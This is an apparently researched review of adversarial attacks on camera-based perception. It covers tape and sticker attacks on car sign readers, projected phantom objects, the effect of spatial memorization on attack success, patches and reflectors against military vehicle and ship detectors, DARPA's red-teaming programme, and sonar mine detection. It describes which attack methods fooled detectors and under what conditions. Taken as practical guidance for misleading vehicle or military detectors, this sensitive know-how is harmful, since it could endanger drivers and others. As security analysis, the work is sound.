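In 2020, the security company McAfee described a test on two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X, whose Mobileye cameras read speed limit signs. McAfee's researchers had computed stickers to fool their own sign classifiers. When they put four of these stickers on a 35 mph sign, the car displayed a limit of 85. They then reduced the alterations until only one strip of black tape, about two inches long, extended the middle of the 3, and the car still displayed 85.

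The misreading could also affect the car's speed. An early version of Tesla's cruise control could take its set speed from the sign reader if the driver switched the cruise control on by double-tapping the lever. In McAfee's test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before it reached that speed.

The tape is weak evidence about computed perturbations, because the computed stickers were unnecessary. A longer middle bar makes a 3 look more like an 8, so a hurried person might make a similar mistake. The result is also limited in scope. Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, and the tape did not fool a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera, although McAfee did very little testing on that vehicle. McAfee called the work "highly academic".

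In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) with phantoms, their name for projected or displayed pictures that such a system treats as real objects. They used no computed patterns. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* describes two rounds of tests. In the first, at night, a Tesla Model X stopped for a pedestrian projected for a fraction of a second, and a Mobileye 630 device gave the driver the wrong speed limit after the researchers projected a road sign.

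The second round of tests used a Tesla with newer hardware and replaced the projectors with screens. *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration in which a 42-inch television on a campus road played a fast-food advertisement. The researchers had added a stop sign to one corner of the picture for half a second. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road.

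Sources disagree on how briefly a sign can appear and still work. Nassi and colleagues' web page gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla. A press report quoted on Slashdot gives 420 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye device, so the web page may list the Mobileye figure for the Tesla by mistake.

A phantom fits only the wider definition of an adversarial example, because the network correctly recognizes a picture of a stop sign and the car's mistake is to obey it. Nassi and colleagues argue that this happens because nobody had trained the models to tell real objects from pictures of them, and that it is not a programming error that a patch could fix. They also found that the Tesla relied on its camera when the data from its depth sensors conflicted with the image, which they attribute to a "better safe than sorry" policy. Such a policy makes a car less likely to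 hit a real pedestrian, but it also makes it easier to stop the car with a picture of one.

All these tests succeeded by making a car respond to rain, a lane, a number or an object that was not there. The one attempt to make a car miss something, the lane line, needed patches that were easy to see. However, each group tested only one or two systems.

### Thirty combinations and two successes

Wang, Xie and colleagues presented the first large comparison at a security conference in February 2025. They knew of only two earlier studies that had tried printed sign attacks on a commercial car. Each study used one model and tried each attack once.

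The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. By agreement with the manufacturers, they did not say which four. They named the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson as candidates, one of which was a decoy. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs and one recognized both, so there were five functions to test.

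Wang, Xie and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests: RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues; the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues; and FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). None of the original groups had released code, so Wang and Xie's team rebuilt the attacks with the original authors' advice. On the models that the attacks were designed for, the rebuilt RP2 hid signs 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), the attack by Zhao and colleagues 84.5% (originally 60.5%), and FTE 98.7% (originally 98.8%). Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the failures on real cars.

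The researchers computed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and put stickers on full-sized stop and 25 mph signs. Three attacks, two substitutes and five functions make 30 combinations. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit as it passed the sign. The timing differs because these cars show a new limit only once it applies.

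| Car and sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Remembered a sign after it had gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every pass. Two of the 30 attacks (6.67%) worked, both on all three passes. In the original papers, the three attacks transferred to other models 51.6% of the time on average.

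Both successes were against Car 2's stop-sign reader, and the other four functions resisted all 24 attacks, so the 6.67% doesn't mean that one altered sign in 15 would fool a passing car. Changing the substitute model also turned complete success into complete failure. RP2 fooled Car 2 when computed on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLO v5, and the reverse was true of Zhao and colleagues' attack.

The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, at 89.8%, and had already fooled a commercial car in its own paper, but it failed in all ten of its combinations. One of the two successes came from RP2, which had the lowest rate, at 18.9%. Wang, Xie and colleagues could not determine why Car 2's stop-sign reader was so weak. Its maker might have adjusted it to avoid false alarms or used an older model design.

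### One detection can be enough

While investigating why so many attacks failed, the researchers discovered spatial memorization. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded every time as if the sign were still there, but Car 1 never did.

If a car with this kind of memory has m chances to store a sign, and a hiding attack works on each with probability p, independently of the others, then

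probability that the sign stays hidden = pᵐ

If a false sign registers at each chance with probability q, it fails to appear only when all m chances fail:

probability that the false sign appears = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign during a pass, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds on only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of passes. A false sign that registers 10% of the time is detected on 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of them. In 2017, Lu and colleagues had counted on a car reading a sign correctly in most frames. A car that remembers signs doesn't need that majority, but its memory also makes it more vulnerable to false signs.

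The number of chances depends on how far away the car can read the sign (d), its speed (v) and how long it needs to see a sign before storing it (t):

m = d / (v · t)

Suppose a car can read a sign from 30 metres and needs 0.27 seconds to store it. At 25 mph, the sign is in range for 2.7 seconds, so the car has ten chances to store it. At 35 mph it has seven, and an attack that works 90% of the time at each chance hides the sign on 47% of passes. At 5 mph, the speed of the rooftop tests, the car has about 50 chances and the attack hides the sign on only 0.5% of passes. If the chances were independent, the slow driving made the hiding attacks look much less effective than they would be on a road. It also makes the two successes more impressive, since those attacks must have worked almost without interruption.

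Real chances are not equally good or independent, and these two differences from the formula have opposite effects on the result. Chances are unequal because an attack's strength varies with distance. If a hiding attack always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half, it hides the sign in 50% of frames but on none of the passes, because the car reads the sign as it gets close. An appearing attack with the same pattern also works in 50% of frames, but it produces a false sign on every pass. For the same average, unequal chances therefore make hiding harder than the formula implies.

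Hiding a sign is easier when the chances are not independent. The sunlight, print and camera stay the same throughout a pass, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If all ten chances always succeeded or failed together, the attack that works at 90% of chances would hide the sign on 90% of passes, and the false sign that works at 10% of chances would appear on only 10% of passes. In a case between these extremes, the hiding attack might work at 99% of chances in good light and 81% in poor light. If the two kinds of light are equally common, the average is still 90%, but the sign stays hidden on 51% of passes.

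Wang, Xie and colleagues used their formulas to rescore the published attacks on stop signs. They measured each attack's success in 5-metre steps up to 30 metres and averaged the results over several speeds and storing times.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Allowing for memorization |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
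| All three, transferred to six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

Zhao and colleagues also designed an appearing attack. It looked weaker than their hiding attack when success was averaged over frames, but stronger after the rescoring. The appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time as a white-box attack and 64.2% when transferred, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding attack. Refinements that help in a frame-by-frame test can also add almost nothing once memorization is taken into account. One design raised the average success of an RP2 appearing attack by 22 percentage points, but with memorization the attack already succeeded 98.2% of the time without that design.

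The rescored transfer rate of 12.6% is not far from the 6.67% measured on the cars, and the researchers suggest that memorization may be a major reason for the low figure. The results for individual cars do not support this very well. Car 1 lacked memorization yet resisted all six attacks, and the only function an attack defeated was in a car that had it. Memorization makes hiding harder in principle, but the differences between these four cars must come from something else, most likely how closely each maker's model resembles the substitutes.

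### How far the four-car result carries

Three passes are too few to show that an attack is useless, because an attack that would succeed on 63% of passes still has about a 5% chance of failing all three. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that changing the signs and driving back to the start took more than two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during a longer session. They also note that each of the thirty combinations gave the same result on all three passes, which suggests that on one sunny afternoon the outcome depended much more on the car and the pattern than on luck.

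The tests took place only between 1 pm and 4 pm in bright sun, so they provide no evidence about rain, dusk or headlights. A faster car would have fewer chances to read the sign but would also capture blurrier images of it, and the rooftop tests cannot show the net effect.

Nobody had tuned the attacks to the cars. This is realistic for an attacker who wants to affect any passing car, but someone targeting one model could rent it and test beforehand which patterns work. Against Car 2's stop-sign reader, the relevant figure for that attacker would be the 100% success of the two effective patterns. The 6.67% figure measures how well the published attacks worked without tuning, so it is not an upper limit on what a determined attacker could do.

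The researchers estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems generous because it counts the total sales of all five candidate brands, including the decoy, although the researchers tested one model from each of four. Cars of the same brand may use different cameras and software.

The tests on the cars also covered only hiding attacks, and the researchers judged them by the dashboard display. UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study said that such attacks can make some autonomous vehicles miss real signs and others detect signs that don't exist, and can lead to speeding and emergency braking. The study tested the attacks that make signs appear on publicly available models, and none of its cars braked or sped up because of a sign. McAfee's test of a single Tesla is better evidence that a misread sign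 can change a car's speed, though that car was much older.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Two years earlier, part of the same group had tested whether altered stop signs would make a complete driving system run the sign, not just make its detector miss it (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*).

They printed the signs from published attacks and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, along the path a car would take. For each stretch of the approach, they measured how often a detector missed the sign. They then ran a simulated car that had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and standard controllers for speed and steering. The simulator generated detections from the stop sign's known position, and the researchers randomly deleted them at the miss rate measured for each distance.

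The tests covered five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The car never crossed the stop line, even though the most effective attack made its detector miss the sign in 71.2% of frames on average.

Braking distance explains much of this. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the attack must make the tracker lose the sign before the car gets that close. Zhao and colleagues' attack on YOLO v3 hid the sign well at long range, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. The tracker was therefore tracking the sign in time for the car to stop, and the attack's effect at closer range made no difference.

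The 71.2% also overstates the attack's success. It is the average for RP2 against YOLO v2, a detector that could not find even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. The average includes the five farthest stretches, which count as near-total successes for the attack even though the detector missed the unaltered sign there too. Over the four nearer stretches, the detector missed the altered sign 35% of the time. From 10 to 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

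Wang, Luo and colleagues then recomputed the attacks for the distances at which the car must decide whether to stop. The car ran the stop sign in about 70% of trials on average, and in 10% to 100% depending on the attack and speed. The earlier attacks had failed partly because their designers had aimed for a high average success rate over all distances rather than for making a car miss its stop.

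The result of zero violations also depended on how hard the car braked. From 35 mph, a car that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs about 20 metres to stop, while one that slows by 3.4 needs 36. The car that brakes more gently therefore has to detect the sign from farther away, where hiding attacks are strongest. The original FTE attack never succeeded at the harder braking rate, but at the gentler rate it made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of another driving system, Autoware.

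Attacks on pedestrian detection were more effective than attacks on stop sign detection. A published T-shirt pattern, meant to hide its wearer from a detector, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs in its original form and 82% after redesign. Against YOLO v2, the original shirt hid the wearer in at least 86% of frames between 15 and 35 metres, which includes the distance at which the car must start to brake.

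The simulation deleted each detection at random, independently of earlier ones. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes a tracker more likely to drop the sign, so the simulation may have understated the attacks' strength. But the simulated car had a tracker and no spatial memorization, which would have made stop signs harder to hide.

### Newer cars and robotaxis

The strongest recent result on commercial cars comes from an appearing attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (November 2025). Researchers printed DiffSign patterns, which an image generator makes to look like logos or street art, as posters 60 centimetres square. On a sunny afternoon, they drove cars from two unnamed leading brands past the posters, ten times in each arrangement, with the poster straight ahead or off to one side. Between runs they drove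 away to clear any sign from the cars' memory. A passenger watching the display saw a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. The researchers had computed the patterns on a public model, without access to the cars.

The gap between 97% and 6.67% is consistent with memorization, but the two studies also used different attacks and may have used different cars, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from memory. The DiffSign researchers expect memorization to make up for conditions that weaken the attack as well. At night, a detector saw their false stop sign in only 47.8% of frames. They calculate that a car with memory would still register it every time, but they did not test this on a car.

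The distance at which a car detects a false sign also affects how the car responds. The researchers give this as the main reason DiffSign could stop a simulated car when older attacks could not. In outdoor tests, a detector recognised Zhao and colleagues' false sign only from about 15 metres but recognised DiffSign from 30 metres. A sign that a car displays for a moment as it drives past may therefore not affect its speed. On the two real cars, the researchers recorded only the display, so their 97% figure does not measure how often the cars would brake dangerously.

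*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 stop-sign simulations as a reason to test attacks on real hardware in a closed loop, where the model's output steers the vehicle and so changes what the camera sees next. Some attacks are now designed from the start to target the whole drive. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a screen on another vehicle shows patterns meant to lead a self-driving car along a route the attacker has chosen, while the car still appears to drive normally. The researchers set up tests in a closed-loop simulator and with a physical vehicle.

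The commercial cars in the tests above had driver-assistance systems, and a person was responsible for the driving. Robotaxis have nobody at the wheel to override a mistake. Waymo's ran in 11 major US cities by August 2026, according to Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026), which lists lidar and radar as well as cameras among the equipment robotaxis depend on. Lidar could reveal that a projected pedestrian has no depth, but it would help less with a printed false sign, which is a real flat object much like the sign it imitates.

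A stored map could help more with signs. A vehicle whose map includes a stop sign could stop there even if stickers hid the sign from its camera. False signs are harder to handle, because a vehicle that ignored every sign missing from its map would also drive past genuine temporary ones, such as those at roadworks. Wang, Xie and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 brands with sign readers used anything but the camera to read signs. Their tests also used temporary signs on a car park roof, which were not on any map.

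## Tests of camera-based detection of military vehicles and ships

A military camera may be kilometres from the vehicle or ship it is used to find, whereas a car's camera passes within a few metres of a road sign. An enemy can also hide things in older ways, such as under camouflage nets. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, asked whether adversarial examples would be worth the effort for an enemy. They imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. In their scenario, AI models search the data because people can examine only a small part of it, and people then check the models' results.

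The RAND study covers only attempts to hide the asset and leaves decoys for later work, partly for lack of time and resources. On roads, making a detector see a false object has usually been easier than hiding a real one, so RAND's sceptical conclusion applies to the harder kind of attack. False targets could also take up the time of the people who check the models' reports.

### How much an attacker needs to know

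The RAND team began with a digital test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a simple classifier that got 73% of unaltered pictures right, then attacked it repeatedly with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker less information each time.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
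| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Keeping the model secret raised accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may have made the attacker's task too easy, because its pictures are so uniform that a substitute model could closely resemble the original. They repeated the last test with blurred training pictures for the attacker, and accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. Blur is a mild handicap compared with those of a foreign army, which would have to collect its own pictures with different cameras and guess what the model had learned to recognise.

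The attacker in this test could also change every pixel. An enemy with that much access could do more destructive things, so the researchers turned to printed patches.

### A Jeep in the desert

The team drove a Jeep Wrangler, with and without printed patches on it, around a property in the Californian desert while a photographer filmed it from a drone. They used three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, one trained on satellite images, one on aerial photographs of cars and one on drone pictures of a Humvee. The attacks were white-box and used expectation over transformation. When they pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three versions.

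In the filmed tests, the patches affected the detectors only when the drone was below about 100 feet. Even then the effect could be small. In the published examples, the detectors reported the Jeep as two objects, which would do little to conceal it.

In their technical paper on the same experiment, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues use harsher wording, calling the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". This may be because they filmed most of their 22 videos from 400 feet, where the patches had no effect. They also say that they judged some results by eye and did not explore the possible conditions systematically.

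The digital and physical tests differed in more than altitude. The researchers had pasted the digital patches into images from the collections used to train the detectors. The film showed a desert, which two of the three detectors had not learned to handle, and one of those often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. Glare and dust also altered the patches' colours. The experiment can't separate these causes, but the patches became less effective as altitude increased, which is good evidence that resolution was one of them.

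A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a camera pointing straight down takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide, each covering a strip of ground 1.3 times as wide as the drone's altitude. From 100 feet, each pixel covers about two centimetres of ground. From 400 feet, it covers about eight, and a four-metre Jeep shrinks from about 200 pixels long to 50. Fifty pixels are still enough to recognise a vehicle, but any detail in the patch finer than eight centimetres is blurred.

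Zhang and colleagues extend this reasoning to aircraft at 25,000 feet and estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field. The estimate depends on the lens, because a telephoto lens puts more pixels on the vehicle, and therefore on the patch, at any distance. But a defender does not need to zoom in that far if the detector can recognise vehicles from few pixels, and RAND recommends building such detectors.

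### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND also argued that even a nearly perfect patch would fail to hide a moving vehicle from video. If the patch works in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the average time between detections is

1 / (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues consider this enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to follow the vehicle accurately. They state in a note that the calculation assumes that errors are uncorrelated from frame to frame.

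As with road signs, detections probably come in runs instead, because the patches' effect depended heavily on the drone's altitude, which changes little between frames. If the average run lasts L frames, the average time from the start of one run to the start of the next is

L / (30 × 0.01) seconds

If detections came in runs of 30 frames, the detector would find the vehicle for one second in every 100. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 46 metres in 3.3 seconds and 1.4 kilometres in 100 seconds.

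Runs of consecutive detections also help the defender. Jia and colleagues' tracker needed six detections in a row. If each frame were independent, a vehicle detected in 1% of frames would almost never produce six in a row, but a one-second run would do so at once. RAND's figure of 3.3 seconds is therefore useful only to a tracker that can link single detections several seconds apart.

The 99% success rate is a very generous figure for the attacker. In the footage, the patches stopped working once the drone climbed, so a higher drone could have watched the Jeep without interruption. This result supports RAND's conclusion better than the calculation does.

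### Reflectors in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves. It works at night. People need long training to read the images, so armies have good reason to give the task to AI. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes that reflect radar strongly and appear as bright spots.

The researchers used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that measures how well a detector finds objects and names them correctly. Their detector scored 57% on images containing ten types of military vehicle. A simulated reflector at the centre of each vehicle lowered the score to 32%, but reflectors scattered at random made no difference. Retraining the detector on images with centred reflectors brought its score back up to 56%.

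The recovery shows that a defender who has noticed a trick can train against it, but not how the retrained detector would handle a different arrangement of reflectors. The researchers expected that large enough reflectors could cover a vehicle completely. They still thought reflectors were a poor way to hide, because bright spots attract attention and might prompt someone to send a camera. The reflectors weren't computed patterns, so the test is closer to ordinary jamming than to an adversarial patch.

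### Patterns on warships

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), by researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO and other institutions, notes that large objects such as planes and ships are hard to conceal with nets, and proposes misleading the detector instead. Navies used "dazzle" paint to mislead human observers in both world wars. The paint was meant to make a ship's course, speed and distance hard to judge, though it did not make the ship hard to see.

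Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, designed patterns to make a classifier label a frigate as a civilian ship. The group, mostly from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, trained some classifiers to separate frigates from cruise ships and others on 93,000 photographs of many kinds of military and civilian ship. They then trained another network to generate the patterns, which they added digitally to a marked area on each frigate without painting a real ship.

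In tests on six photographs, a pattern computed on a frigate-and-cruise-ship classifier fooled that classifier on five, but fooled none of the three classifiers trained on the wider range of ships. Covering the same area with a checkerboard or a piece of a cruise ship fooled no classifier, so the computed pattern's effect did not come merely from hiding part of the ship.

With only six photographs, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. The classifiers also had only two labels to choose from and did not have to find the ship first.

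The researchers then computed a pattern on four classifiers at once, aiming to make them unsure instead of completely wrong. Each of the four labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian. Uncertainty could matter to a navy that needs a confident answer before it raises an alarm or lets a ship pass. But the researchers tested the pattern only on the classifiers they had used to compute it, so the result is weak evidence of how it would affect an unknown one.

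Distance would probably weaken these patterns too. In an earlier study, *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Brattli and colleagues found that the patterns fooled the classifier less as their quality declined. Loss of contrast or resolution weakened them more than added noise did, and haze and distance at sea reduce both contrast and resolution. The group had some early success in computing patterns that better withstood such losses.

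### Perturbations added after the lens

Dutch researchers have also studied attacks that alter the camera's data. *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO models*, from Delft University of Technology, examines whether one such attack, TOG, carries over between versions of the YOLO detector in maritime images. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used the same attack on a detector of military and civilian vehicles. They computed a single faint perturbation, which changed pixel values by at most 8 levels out of 255, and added it to every frame of recorded video.

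In daytime infrared video, the perturbation cut the detector's mean average precision from 55% to 7%. The researchers had computed the perturbation only from vehicles at 1,500 metres, but it worked from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. At 4,500 metres, though, the detector scored only 10% even without the attack. Shuffling the perturbation's values into a random order lowered the average score only to 46%, so the pattern itself caused most of the drop.

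Unlike a printed patch, a perturbation added after the lens stays sharp however far away the vehicle is. This helps to explain why distance did not protect the detector in RAND's test.

Changing the sensor weakened the attack much more. The perturbation computed for daytime infrared reduced scores by an average of 97% on new vehicles in the same kind of video, but by only 29% in visible-light video. A perturbation computed for visible light reduced scores in daytime infrared by 7%. Van Lier and colleagues agree with RAND that military security makes such an attack unlikely, but they take it more seriously than RAND does because the consequences could be severe and an insider, supplier or maintenance worker might gain the necessary access.

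### Cameras that come closer

RAND's conclusion depends on the camera's distance from its target, and small drones can get closer. A cheap drone with onboard recognition software may search from a few dozen metres up, where its camera can resolve a printed pattern. It also has little computing power and may have to use a small network, a kind Hartnett and colleagues say they did not test.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patches on three ordinary cars, with cameras about 40 metres up a building and on a drone at about 60 metres. They used a white-box attack against YOLOv3, an old detector. To measure the effect, they divided the detector's average confidence that an object was present when a patch was used by its average confidence without one.

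With a patch on the roof, this ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34 in the tests from the building and between 0.21 and 0.75 in those from the drone. The ratio measures how much the patch lowers the detector's confidence, not how often the detector misses the car. If a detector is 0.95 confident without a patch and discards detections below 0.5, a ratio of 0.25 lowers its average confidence to 0.24, which is too low to report the car, while a ratio of 0.75 lowers it only to 0.71, which is still high enough.

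The results still conflict with two of RAND's claims. Some patches had a strong effect at a height of about 200 feet, twice the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. Patches also worked on the roofs of moving cars, although RAND had called them infeasible for mobile vehicles. Differences in the cameras, patches or detectors could explain the conflict. Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so these measurements may not be new.

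The digital tests also ranked the patch placements in the wrong order. Patches on the ground around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 86%, against 73% for a patch on the roof, but the roof patch generally worked better on film. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in position and changes of view disturb the relation between a car and the pattern around it. Woo and Lee fairly emphasise that the patches remained effective, and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) just as fairly cites their paper for its large gap between digital and physical results.

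The US Army has studied the problem at a much smaller scale. For *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra used a smartphone to photograph plastic models of two armoured vehicles, the M2 Bradley and the M1064 mortar carrier. They changed the models' appearance to see how this degraded a neural network's performance, and called the work an initial foray. The models were at 1:35 scale, so one photographed from one metre looks as large as a real vehicle would from 35 metres. The method therefore reproduces a close view, but not the haze, dust or vibration that would affect a real drone's camera.

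Even a low-flying drone is not always within range of a patch. One that approaches a vehicle at 20 metres a second covers the last 100 feet in about a second and a half. If it recognised the vehicle from farther away and its tracker has already started, the patch has to break an existing track instead of preventing one. A patch has a better chance against a drone that searches slowly and low. Closer cameras therefore weaken RAND's argument for some kinds of drone, but not for all.

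### Is a computed pattern better than a net?

RAND's other main argument is that a net is more cost-effective than a computed patch. A net works against people as well as models, and its user does not need to know which detector the enemy has. Designing a patch requires knowledge of the detector or a good substitute model, and the patch may be useless once the enemy discovers it and retrains. Zhang and colleagues compare this with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when it was important to recognise quickly that the enemy had defeated a device and to replace it.

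The study reports no trial of the Jeep under a net, so it did not test the claim on vehicles. It measured computed methods against crude ones only on voice recordings. Software identified speakers correctly 82% of the time in unaltered recordings, 70% after a computed perturbation, 56% with added static and 32% after the researchers reduced the sampling rate. But they had taken the computed attack from work on transcription software rather than speaker identification, which gave the crude methods an advantage.

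Woo and Lee's digital tests provide better support for RAND's view. The detector's mean average precision was 56% without a patch, 20% with a random pattern on the roof, and 6% with a computed one. The random pattern therefore achieved nearly three-quarters of the computed pattern's reduction in precision. The computed pattern had a clearer advantage in lowering the detector's confidence, which it cut by 73%, compared with 29% for the random one. The Norwegian ship tests support the opposite view, because ordinary patterns had no effect, so the value of computing a pattern seems to depend on the object and the model.

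RAND's own scenario also suggests a use for patterns that only a machine would misread. People in it check what the models report and see little else, so they may never see an object that the models miss. A bright pattern would then be no disadvantage until someone looked at the original images, when it would become a serious one by showing that something was worth hiding. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would put a net, a plain covering and a computed pattern on the same vehicle and compare what detectors and people found.

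### DARPA's field exercises

The US military's research agency, DARPA, is now paying for tests under more realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* describes a programme to build a red team, a group that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The agency's view is less reassuring than RAND's. It says nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown". The lack of demonstrations could mean that the attacks are impractical or that too few people have tried them in the field.

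The teams will attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists colour cameras and lidar on the ground vehicles, and colour and thermal cameras on the drones. The teams must consider several sensors, and they will receive different amounts of information about the systems to show how much that knowledge helps. The programme also welcomes experts in breaking into computers, so it can cover the digital access that RAND set aside.

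DARPA awarded several contracts in 2026. BAE Systems received about $3.9 million in February, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), and Lockheed Martin received about $4.7 million, according to BidPulsar's notice of the same name. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

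SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a schedule of four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, and then similar exercises with drones. No results had appeared by early December 2026. If the schedule began with the February contracts, the drone exercises will start in about March 2027.

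## Studies of sonar and naval mine detection

Mine hunters search with sound because seawater absorbs radio waves and scatters light. Their software scans images made from echoes for mines, much as a car's software scans camera images for road signs.

### How a mine hunt works

An uncrewed underwater vehicle first travels back and forth over the seabed with a side-scan sonar, which sends pulses of sound to both sides and records the echoes. Each pulse produces one row of pixels. The time an echo takes to return gives the distance to whatever reflected it, and the echo's strength sets the pixel's brightness. As the vehicle moves, software stacks the rows into a long grey picture of the seabed, with a gap or a poor-quality strip directly beneath the vehicle.

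Software marks objects in sonar images that might be mines. An object on the seabed usually returns a strong echo and blocks sound from reaching the ground behind it, so it appears as a bright spot with a dark shadow on the side away from the sonar. In *A study on modern deep learning detection algorithms for automatic target recognition*, Steiniger, Groen and colleagues (2021) prepared training images for such detectors by drawing one box around each object's bright spot and shadow.

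The length of the shadow depends on the object's height and on where the sonar was. If the sonar is at height H above a flat seabed, the object is at horizontal distance r and the shadow has length L, then the object's height is

h = H · L / (r + L)

If a sonar 10 metres above the seabed records a 2-metre shadow behind an object 40 metres away, the object is about 48 centimetres high. From 20 metres up, the same object would cast a shadow of only about 1 metre, so it can look quite different on two passes at different heights.

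In the last step, a diver, or a vehicle with a camera or a finer sonar, inspects the object at each marked position to find out whether it is a mine, a rock or an old oil drum. The team destroys or removes it only after this inspection. The US Navy wants to destroy mines from a safe distance. Ceder (2026) reports in *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology* that the Navy named three winners of a contest for such equipment in October.

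Analysts used to search sonar images for objects only after the underwater vehicle had returned. According to *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024), researchers are now moving the software on board so that the vehicle can react to what it finds during the survey. The networks can be small enough to run there. In *Hunting for Naval Mines with Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhardt, Parikh and colleagues (2017) reached 98% accuracy with modest networks, compared with 78% for an older kind of model. Their networks needed about 0.3% as many weights as those then popular for sorting photographs into many classes.

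### What a miss and a false alarm cost

An accuracy of 98% is not enough for a navy to judge the software, because the figure combines two errors with very different consequences. If the software misses a mine, a ship may hit it in a lane that the navy has declared safe. If the software marks a rock as a mine, a team loses time checking it. These checks correct only false alarms, because teams don't inspect unmarked locations.

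Even a low miss rate adds up over a minefield. If software finds each mine with a probability of 98% and its misses are independent, the chance that it finds all of 20 mines is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The chance that it misses at least one is therefore about one in three. A second, equally good pass with independent misses would reduce the chance that any mine remains undetected to about 0.8%.

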